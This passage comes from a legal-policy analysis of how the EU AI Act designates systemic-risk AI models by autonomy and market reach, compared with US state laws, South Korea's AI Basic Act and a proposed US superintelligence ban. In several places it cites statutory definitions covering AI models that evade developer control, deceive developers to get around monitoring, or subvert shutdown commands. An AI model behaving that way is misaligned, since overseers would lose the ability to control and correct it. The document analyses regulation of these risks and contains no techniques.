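The Code lists operating autonomously and planning over long periods among the capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk. A separate list covers the circumstances in which a model operates, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems. The Code thus separates what a model can do from what it is allowed to do, which Annex XIII does not. The second list also includes scalability, with parallel running and fast responses as examples. Scalability in this sense is closer to running many copies of a model than to a model improving with more computing.

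When testing a model, the Code requires providers to use state-of-the-art techniques to elicit what it can do, which may include changing its scaffold, tools and computing budget. Their testing must also match how they expect people to use the model, based on planned products and known uses of similar models. The Code also lists, as possible safety measures, techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify the agents and monitor incidents.

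None of this binds the Commission when it decides whether to designate a model. But it would be odd to make that decision without considering the tools customers are likely to use, and then require the provider of a designated model to test it with those tools.

Gardhouse and Oueslati write that the Code also leaves open what counts as "foreseeable" integration into agents, and what providers should do to reduce the risk of losing control of them. The Code recognises risks from interactions between agents, in which no single output is harmful, but they note that it doesn't explain how to reduce these risks or whether model providers are responsible for them. They want guidance from the AI Office on all three points. A definition of foreseeable integration could also help decide whose tools count under Annex XIII.

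### Proposals for agents, and objections

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published a report on agents under the Act in 2025. In a talk about that work, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet (2025) defines agents technically as general-purpose models with added scaffolding, and operationally by their autonomy and their ability to interact with the world. The Act's rules on models and its rules on systems therefore both apply to agents. The Future Society grouped possible safety measures by the Act's articles and by who in the supply chain could take them.

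Under this approach, designation is useful for risks that arise in many agents, because it can require the model's provider to test for and reduce them. The rules on systems, not designation, would have to make one careless company restrict the permissions in its own product.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't define "agent" and argues that legislators deliberately chose to regulate systems rather than "architectural patterns". Calling a product an agent should therefore have no legal effect. But the paper accepts that functions typical of agents, including multi-step planning, using tools without human direction and adapting along the way, can increase risk. Annex XIII can take these functions into account without a definition of agents, regardless of how a model is marketed.

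A provider could also object that it would be held responsible for its customers' choices, and providers of open models could argue this more strongly than providers of closed ones. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can watch for dangerous uses, limit the number of sessions or cut off a customer. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of this. In that case, the Commission would have to justify the designation by what the model can do with ordinary tools rather than by the most dangerous agent anyone had built with it.

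Measuring autonomy may also add less to the other evidence than it seems to. Naam could estimate time horizons from a general capabilities index only because the two tend to rise together. If the Commission found that a model scored near the frontier on general benchmarks and had a long time horizon, it would partly be counting the same strength twice.

Autonomy matters most as a criterion when a model's results on long tasks differ from its results on other tests. A model trained mainly for programming might be well behind the leading models in science and general knowledge but match them on week-long software and cybersecurity tasks. The four-benchmark formula could exclude this model even though it was as useful to an attacker as the best ones. The Commission could reasonably treat autonomy as decisive here if it tested the models under the same conditions and could explain why the long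 tasks were relevant to a systemic risk.

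## How is a model's market reach counted?

Points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII concern a model's number of business users and end-users, but neither gives a method for counting them. A provider knows how many accounts it has issued, but it may not know how many people use its model inside another company's product or from a downloaded copy. Depending on the method, the count for a single model can be a few dozen or many millions. A 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre proposes a common method, but it relies on monthly reports that the AI Act may not let the Commission demand. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026 under the Digital Services Act's user threshold, but that threshold is based on the users of a service, not of a model.

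### What the figure of 10,000 does

Under point (f), a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is not a presumption of systemic risk, and reach alone is probably not enough for designation. Below 10,000 business users, the Commission can still find a high impact, but it needs other evidence, such as the size of the businesses that depend on the model. Point (g), which covers end-users, sets no threshold.

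The threshold of 10,000 is low, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses and 10,000 is fewer than one in 3,000 of them. It is also easier to reach because point (f) refers to a model's availability, not its use. Suppose 12,000 EU businesses have accounts with a provider that offers five models, and only 300 of them still use the oldest. On a literal reading of point (f), the provider has made the oldest model available to all 12,000.

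The Annex doesn't define a business user. A company whose 500 employees share one contract would most naturally count as one user, and a freelancer with a personal account may not count. The Annex also sets no period for the count, so dormant accounts could be included. Its threshold of 10,000 business users probably comes from the Digital Markets Act, which counts business users active over a year.

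### Who counts as a user?

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input that it responds to, for example in a chat window. Reading an AI-written article or having a spam filter sort one's email doesn't count. If such indirect exposure were included, almost every internet user would count toward every major model's reach.

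Direct users are easiest to count when they log in to a chatbot, because the company that runs it can count the registered users who send more than a set number of requests in a month. For people without accounts, the study proposes counting IP addresses, which identify internet connections. This is less accurate because one person can use several. Including people without accounts can change the count a great deal. According to the European Commission, LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users a month in the EU and 132.5 million logged-out visits, although one person can make several visits. Point (g) mentions only registered end-users, so a provider could keep its count down by letting people use its chatbot without an account.

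Röttger and colleagues assume that most companies already track these numbers. Some can't do so precisely. The search company DuckDuckGo estimates its EU users from survey data. Its *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* page lists 600,000 users, plus or minus 618,000, for its chatbot, Duck.ai.

Users are harder to count when they reach a model through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The study proposes counting the accounts that make more than a set number of requests to the model. It rejects counting API keys, the passwords that software uses, because one customer can create many and they aren't tied to a particular model. It also rejects counting requests, because one customer can send millions. But an account may belong to a single researcher or to an app with a million users, so counting accounts can greatly underestimate the number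 of users.

To correct this, the study proposes that whoever runs the app report its users as well. Under the same rule, a cloud company that hosts a model with downloadable weights would report how many people use it there. The study leaves out people who run a model on their own computers for themselves, on the assumption that they won't add up to millions.

Röttger and colleagues reject every public substitute they consider, including downloads, "likes" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, search volume and news coverage. These measure popularity but can't show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. One download might serve a hobbyist or a company's entire customer base. They also reject surveys, mainly because people often don't know which model they are using.

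The proposal's legal basis is its weakest part. Röttger and colleagues use "model provider" for anyone who makes a model available to users, including cloud hosts and app makers. They leave open whether the Act permits the reporting they propose. Article 91 lets the Commission request information from providers as the Act defines them, which is a narrower group, so the Commission would probably depend on companies outside that group to cooperate.

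### An invented example

Marl, a fictional company, sells access to its model through an API to 60 businesses in the EU. A phone maker uses it for a voice assistant with 9 million registered users. A travel website uses it for a chatbot that 2 million people consult each month without registering. A newspaper group uses it to write summaries that 6 million people read. The other 57 businesses use it internally, with 30,000 employees in total. If nobody appears in more than one group, the possible counts are:

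| What the Commission counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Registered business users | 60 |
| End-users registered with Marl | 0 |
| End-users registered with Marl's customers | 9.03 million |
| People who interact directly with the model | 11.03 million |
| Everyone who interacts with the model or reads its output | 17.03 million |

Marl is far below the threshold for the presumption in point (f). Under point (g), the count depends on where end-users must be registered, which the Annex doesn't specify. Counting only Marl's own accounts would give zero for a model that millions of people talk to, so also counting users registered elsewhere makes more sense.

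The Commission would then have to count the users. Marl can see how many requests the phone maker sends, but not how many people make them. For example, 900 million requests a month could come from 9 million users averaging 100 requests each, or from 18 million averaging 50. If Marl had published its model's weights and the phone maker ran its own copy, Marl wouldn't see the requests either.

### Where to set the thresholds

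Röttger and colleagues propose two thresholds. The first determines which companies must report, based on a company's monthly users across all the general-purpose models it offers. The researchers expect this threshold to be in the thousands, which would make hundreds of companies report. The regulator could adjust it to cover, say, 90 percent of all users or the 100 largest companies. A company that passed the threshold would keep reporting until it showed that its user count had fallen below it.

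The second threshold applies to each model's total users across all these companies, and it determines when reach counts as a relevant factor in systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues suggest that it might be set at millions of users, so that only the most widely used models pass it, but they give no exact number because nobody has the data to choose one. They expect a few models to have many millions of users each and many others to have very few. They would start the monthly reports several months before fixing the thresholds. To count as a user, someone should have to make more than one request, which excludes people who try a model once, but the minimum should be low enough to include casual users.

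Adding up companies' reports counts some people twice. Röttger and colleagues think the effect is negligible, but they give no figures, and it could decide a close case. If 1.5 million people used both Marl's voice assistant and its travel chatbot, the true number of direct users would be about 9.5 million instead of 11 million. The model would then exceed a threshold of 10 million only because of the double counting.

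### What harm does reach cause?

The study covers harms that occur only because many people use the same model. Chatbots influence what information people see and how it is framed. A slight bias may have little effect on any one user but a noticeable effect on society when millions use the model. For instance, if a biased model changed the opinion of one user in 200, it would change 100,000 opinions among 20 million users. The study's examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, and one that treats American customs as the norm everywhere.

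A model can cause these harms without being near the frontier and without anyone misusing it. Röttger and colleagues think the harms are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But given the large number of users and the known biases of models, they consider it almost certain that the harms are already happening, whereas experts disagree about how likely the frontier risks are. Röttger and colleagues don't measure any effect on public opinion, so the size of the harm is unknown.

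Röttger and colleagues also ask whether the duties that follow designation would do anything about a model's political slant. The third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, current when they wrote, singled out four risks, all from frontier capabilities, and put risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination on a secondary list. Some of its measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would not help. Röttger and colleagues still found most of the duties general enough to apply. For example, a provider could include tests for bias in the risk reports it has to write.

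The final Code has a similar emphasis. According to Hacker and colleagues, it specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that discrimination or false information will necessarily get attention in practice. The duties would therefore reduce the harms that come from a model's wide reach only if the provider took those harms seriously on its own or the AI Office insisted.

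Röttger and colleagues note other drawbacks of using reach as a criterion. More providers would have extra duties, the regulator would need expertise in social harms as well as dangerous capabilities, and some countries regard bias as a political matter rather than a safety problem.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has a much simpler test. Online platforms and search engines get extra duties when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission usually relies on what companies report.

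OpenAI's figures show how quickly reach can change. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million monthly users as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that by October 2025 the Commission had begun assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026, when OpenAI's latest figure was 159.1 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page has since given 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

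That number covers only ChatGPT's search features, and OpenAI warns against using it for any other purpose. It also doesn't show which models people used, so the Commission couldn't simply adopt it for point (g).

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) classifies ChatGPT as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists several duties that have no equivalent for systemic-risk models, including yearly independent audits, a public archive of advertisements and data access for approved researchers. The archive matters because ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe the same month.

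| | Digital Services Act designation | Annex XIII designation |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One service, including its search features and advertising | One model, in every product that uses it |
| User threshold | 45 million a month | None for end-users; 10,000 business users for a presumption about one criterion |
| Risks the company must assess | Illegal content and harm to minors, wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security | Systemic risks specific to high-impact capabilities |
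| Main duties beyond risk assessment and mitigation | Audits, advertisement archive, data access for researchers | Model evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity |

When one service is very popular, the Digital Services Act is a better tool than Annex XIII for addressing the biases that worry Röttger and colleagues, because it expressly covers fundamental rights and elections and doesn't require advanced capabilities. OpenAI's leading models almost certainly exceed the compute threshold, so they don't need an Annex XIII designation.

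None of the products built on Marl's model comes close to 45 million users, and a model on its own is neither a platform nor a search engine. Only the AI Act could take account of the model's combined use across all these products. Hacker and colleagues distinguish this "vertical" spread into the products built on a model from "horizontal" spread among a platform's users.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act can also overlap. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a designated platform or search engine contains an AI model, the provider's duties under the AI Act should be presumed fulfilled unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this works only if companies assess the model and the service together, because a platform can spread a model's errors to far more people.

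### Do the 2025 court rulings on user counts apply?

In September 2025 the EU's General Court decided three cases about counting users under the Digital Services Act. The rulings don't bind the Commission under Annex XIII, because the court was interpreting terms and procedures that the AI Act doesn't share, but two points from them could also apply there.

The first concerns a company that can't separate its users. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the part for other sellers is an online platform. Zalando claimed about 30 million users for that part, based on that part's share of sales. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the Commission could count all 83 million people who used the site, because Zalando couldn't tell which of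 them had seen other sellers' products.

The Commission might use the same argument against a model provider with 25,000 business accounts and no record of which are in the EU, but the argument would be weaker. Annex XIII refers to registered users, whereas the Digital Services Act counts people who merely see content. The Commission also has to show that at least 10,000 of the businesses are established in the EU.

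The General Court of the European Union has also ruled on where the Commission must set out its method for counting users. To calculate the supervisory fees that large platforms pay, the Commission had estimated every platform's users with data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached the method to each fee decision. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted the common method and the outside data but annulled TikTok's fee decision because the method should have been set out in a delegated act. A parallel ruling for Meta had the same result.

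That ruling depends on a provision that requires the Commission to set the detailed fee method by delegated act. The AI Act allows but does not require the Commission to specify the Annex XIII criteria that way, so it can probably count one provider's users and explain its method in the designation itself. If it applied a standard method to every provider, it would be safer to adopt a delegated act first, because the judges treated the attachment to TikTok's decision as a general rule rather than as part of the reasoning in one case. A delegated act could also settle what "registered" means and over what period to count.

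The case law may still change. Zalando said it would appeal, according to RTÉ. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat have brought new cases disputing, among other things, how the Commission uses user numbers to set its fees.

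## Does any other frontier AI law apply because of autonomy?

Among the laws enacted so far for developers of frontier AI models, the EU's AI Act appears to be the only one that lists a model's level of autonomy as a factor in deciding whether extra duties apply. Autonomy is only one discretionary factor in Annex XIII, however, and does not trigger those duties by itself. California, New York and Illinois base their triggers on training compute and, for the heavier duties, on the developer's revenue. South Korea also starts from compute. The three state laws address models that act without supervision or escape control, but only in their definitions of harm and in their duties, which apply only to models already covered. A bill in the US Congress would go much further than Annex XIII by banning any system with one of six "precursor" traits, at least one of which is close to autonomy.

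### Trigger, harm and duty

A law can mention autonomy in its trigger (the condition that brings a model or developer under the law), in its definition of the harm it is meant to prevent, or in the duties it imposes. Suppose a law applies only to dams more than 15 metres high, defines the danger as an uncontrolled release of water, and requires owners to check for leaks every year. A ten-metre dam that leaks badly is outside this law because leaks are not part of the trigger. The US state laws treat autonomy in much the same way, mentioning it in the harms or duties but not in the trigger.

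One way to test whether a law's trigger depends on autonomy is to compare two hypothetical models that differ only in autonomy. Both took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, have the same users and do equally well on exam questions, but only one can finish a week-long software project without help. Under Annex XIII, the Commission might designate that model but not the other. If a law must treat the two models alike, its trigger doesn't depend on autonomy, even if its text mentions autonomy.

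Many AI laws mention autonomy in their definition of AI, so searching for the word is a misleading way to find laws that apply because of it. The AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, uses similar wording in the definition it has promoted as a common standard. Such definitions exclude some simple software, but they don't distinguish a chatbot from an agent that works alone for days.

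### California: compute first, autonomy afterwards

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold. A developer is "large", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

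The law defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and Annex XIII also uses the phrase "level of autonomy". A frontier model must first be an AI model, so this definition is technically part of what makes the law apply. But a model with very little autonomy meets the definition as easily as one with a great deal, so the phrase doesn't affect which models the law covers.

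Autonomous conduct matters much more in the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
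- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second and third items concern autonomy directly. If a criminal directs every step of a cyberattack and uses a model only to write code, the attack doesn't fit the second item, but it may fit if the model chooses the targets and breaks in by itself. The law therefore makes the absence of human supervision part of the harm, while Annex XIII treats autonomy as evidence of what a model can do.

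The definition of a critical safety incident also includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring too, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk, by default every three months.

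None of this would apply to the fictional Tarn-3, whose training compute was about a seventeenth of California's threshold. If it escaped Tarn's control and injured someone, Tarn would have no duty under this law to report the incident. If Tarn had also trained a model above the threshold, the law would encourage it to report the Tarn-3 incident but not require it to. The law's whistleblower protections are broader and cover dangers from any general model a frontier developer makes.

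### Two indirect ways autonomy can matter in California

Making a model more autonomous can bring it under California's law if the developer does so through further training, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, count towards the 10^26-operation threshold. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 to train the model on long tasks with tools. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered because of its training compute, and it would be covered even if the extra operations had been used to train it on poetry. A better scaffold can also raise autonomy, but it adds no training compute.

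The other way autonomy can matter is through the company's own framework. A large developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds to the results. It must then follow the framework it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company promises to add a second layer of monitoring once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, meaning the model completes half of the tasks that take people that long. If a model reaches that level and the company doesn't add the monitoring, the company may have broken state law.

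In that case autonomy would trigger a legally enforceable measure, which is more than it does in Annex XIII. But the company would have chosen the threshold itself, and could revise it by publishing a new framework with a justification. The law would already apply to the company because its compute and revenue made it a large frontier developer, and autonomy would determine only which precautions it had to take.

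### Could California add autonomy to its trigger?

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend any changes to the Legislature. No official can change the definitions alone, so the Legislature would have to pass any changes.

The law's instructions for this review also favour compute. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but it can't know how autonomous a model will be until it has trained and tested the model. The third consideration favours compute less clearly, because outsiders can test a model's autonomy once it is on sale, which is sometimes easier than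 checking an undisclosed compute total.

California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Annex XIII lets the Commission designate some of those models without a new law, though the equivalence test limits how far behind the frontier they can be.

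### New York and Illinois

To trigger New York's original law, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

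The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Its definitions of an AI model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident also match, so autonomy appears in the same places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's law.

New York's law differs more in the powers it gives officials. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law, including extra requirements to report or publish information. It could probably require covered developers to disclose how long their models can work without supervision. But an implementing rule ordinarily can't change a threshold set by statute, so the office couldn't use this power to cover a highly autonomous model trained with 10^25 operations. It can recommend changes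 to the law in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) again uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, along with the duty to manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight.

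The Illinois act doesn't itself contain the phrase "level of autonomy". It borrows its definition of AI from another state law, on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Its trigger otherwise works like California's, which is further evidence that the phrase doesn't affect whether California's law applies.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will check whether developers comply with the law's framework and reporting rules, which could include whether a company kept its promise to assess the risk of its models evading oversight. This may make the duties on autonomy more effective than in the other two states, but it doesn't extend them to more developers. The state's emergency management agency can recommend changes to the law from 2029, but it has no power to change the threshold.

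None of the three states lets an official designate an individual model, so officials there can't act on a model's autonomy. This is a larger difference from the EU than the choice of factors, because an official who could designate models could consider autonomy even if the law didn't mention it.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems reach a threshold of cumulative training compute, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. By most accounts, the decree also limits the duties to systems that use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

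Officials might consider autonomy when judging how serious those effects could be. This could affect whether the duties apply to a system above 10^26 FLOP, but it couldn't make them apply to one below it. The Act otherwise refers to autonomy in its general definition of an AI system. The duties in Article 32 cover identifying and reducing risks and responding to safety incidents, but they don't single out autonomous conduct or loss of control.

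The government can change the threshold by amending the decree, without a new act of parliament. That gives it more freedom than officials have in the three US states. But Article 32 requires it to set a level of compute, so it couldn't use the decree to replace the compute threshold with a test of autonomy.

A separate part of the Korean Act covers "high-impact" AI, which it defines mainly by area of use, such as health care, energy and loan decisions. Human involvement in the final decision may matter under these rules. They concern how a system is used, so a small, specialised system can fall under them.

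China has regulated AI mainly through separate rules for particular kinds of service. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement is closer to Annex XIII's criteria on reach than to its reference to autonomy. A non-binding 2025 safety framework resembles Annex XIII more closely, as it suggests grading risks by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. The claim that the EU is unique is least secure for China. Chinese agencies issue many rules and technical standards, and one for AI agents could well introduce levels of autonomy.

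### The American precedent from 2023

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came close to setting a trigger that depended on autonomy. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were evading human control or oversight through deception, helping with weapons of mass destruction, and helping with powerful cyberattacks.

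This example was part of the definition of the class, so in principle it helped determine which models companies had to report. The definition could have covered one of two models with equal numbers of parameters because only that one could evade control. In practice, compute decided which models companies had to report. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. The department had not finalised any when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

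The AI Act also relies on compute to decide most cases. But unlike the executive order's definition, Annex XIII comes with a procedure for applying the other factors to a particular model.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department issued safety rules. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

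Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This second definition doesn't use the word "autonomy", but a system would need a great deal of it to meet the definition.

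The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, explains that a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even for internal use. The article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together identify five:

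- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it;
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The first of these five traits comes close to autonomy in general, though none of them is the same as it. The first trait covers models that automate research without people directing each step, but also models that only accelerate research and could still need constant direction. A system may also need to act independently to change its own functions. By contrast, a chatbot with no tools could deceive its user or explain how to make a weapon.

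The sponsors' summary also mentions subverting shutdown commands, a clear case of evading control, but as a dangerous capability that the new department would have developers remove, not as part of the definition of which systems to ban. If the list of precursor traits is only illustrative, a court might accept other traits that could lead to superintelligence, and high autonomy would be an obvious candidate.

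The bill could ban one of the two models that differ only in autonomy without banning the other. If the more autonomous model could run AI research projects by itself and the other could only answer researchers' questions, the first would have a precursor trait and the second might not. Autonomy therefore matters more under the bill than under Annex XIII, because a single trait would be enough to trigger the ban and no official would have to weigh it against other evidence.

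Reason's main objection is also based on that strength. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. By their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies now operate. Reason accepts that people could argue over what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

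The objection to the drafting is sound. AI systems already do some research tasks without help and fail at others, so a workable ban would have to specify how much of the research process a model must automate. Autonomy could still be a suitable trigger, though, and the sponsors may want to stop some existing systems, in which case the broad coverage is intentional. Annex XIII avoids the drafting problem by leaving the judgment to the Commission, but a provider then can't tell from the text how much autonomy would count toward designation.

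The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. Cappelletti reported in September that it faced long odds, and it will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. But Casar told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Such a law would be triggered by one particular kind of autonomous work. It would also need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term that Reason notes the present bill uses only once and never defines.

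### Other bills in Congress

Other federal proposals refer to autonomy as something to study. Senate bill S. 2938 would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the programme would help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence and loss of human oversight. The programme would therefore study loss of oversight rather than use it as a condition for entry.

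Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes a research programme on detecting and preventing self-preservation, self-replication and AI systems setting their own goals. These behaviours are closer to what people usually fear about autonomous AI than anything in Annex XIII. But the programme is meant to develop methods for monitoring them, which a regulator would need before it could use these behaviours as a legal test.

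The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) may be a broader proposal. This draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan has a title on governing frontier AI. They released it for discussion in June, so its definitions could still change before a vote.

### The laws compared

| Law or bill | Status | Trigger | Where autonomy or loss of control appears | Can an official change the trigger? |
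|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Trigger, as one factor in designation; risk assessment under the Code of Practice | Yes, the Commission by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Harm and incident definitions; duties | No, only recommend changes |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | No, but the state can add reporting rules |
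| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; framework and audits from 2028 | Same as California | Same as California | No, only recommend changes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions on technology and risk | General definition of an AI system; possibly the judgment of risk | Yes, by decree, but it must remain a compute threshold |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Dangerous capabilities in principle; 10^26 operations for interim reporting | Definition of the class | Yes, while it was in force |
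| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Superintelligence or a precursor trait | Trigger, through related traits such as automating AI research | Not yet law |

The table leaves out the basic definitions of AI in California, New York and EU law because, although they mention autonomy, they don't separate more autonomous models from less autonomous ones.

The EU law is also unusual in letting the Commission change its trigger by delegated act. The Commission could add a measure of autonomy to the benchmarks for high-impact capabilities, the ordinary basis for classifying a model as systemic-risk, or define the level-of-autonomy criterion in Annex XIII. Officials in California, New York and Illinois would need new legislation to do either.

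### How much of the claim survives

Other frontier AI measures, past and proposed, also have triggers related to autonomy. The 2023 executive order had one in its definition, and the proposed ban on superintelligence would have a stronger one. Such triggers are common outside frontier AI. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the test for a self-driving vehicle is whether it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. EU data protection law has special rules for some decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

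These examples also show that lawmakers can define autonomy when the task is narrow. On a given kind of road, a car either needs a person to monitor the driving or it doesn't. A general-purpose model can need constant help with one task and none with another, which makes a single legal threshold much harder to write.

Of the frontier AI laws enacted in the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, only the EU's AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy as a factor in deciding whether extra duties apply. It is also the only one under which autonomy could help subject a model below the compute threshold to those duties.

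Autonomy matters less than even this version suggests. California's law automatically covers a developer that passes 10^26 operations, but no level of autonomy has a comparable effect in the EU, and the provider has no duty to report it. The Commission could designate a model with little autonomy because of its other capabilities, or decline to designate a highly autonomous model that was behind the most advanced models in most other ways.

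If a new scaffold made Tarn-3 far better at working alone, with no further training, the Commission would have a new reason to consider designating it in the EU, but the model's status in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea would not change.

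## Which models below the compute threshold could the Commission designate?

On the public evidence, the best candidate is a language model that comes close to the frontier with unusually little compute, as DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025. A small model trained as an agent could also qualify if it kept up with the leading models on long tasks. Designating a popular model of modest ability would be legally risky. The Commission probably could not designate ESM3, a protein-design model, because the Commission's guidelines tie generality to language.

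| Candidate | General-purpose? | Criteria in its favour | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | Yes | Benchmarks | The frontier had moved on by the time the power applied |
| A small model for agents | Yes | Autonomy, tools, scalability | Usually still behind the best models |
| A popular model of modest ability | Yes | Business users, end-users | Reach alone is probably not enough |
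| ESM3 | Probably not | Biological sequences | Fails before the criteria apply |

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

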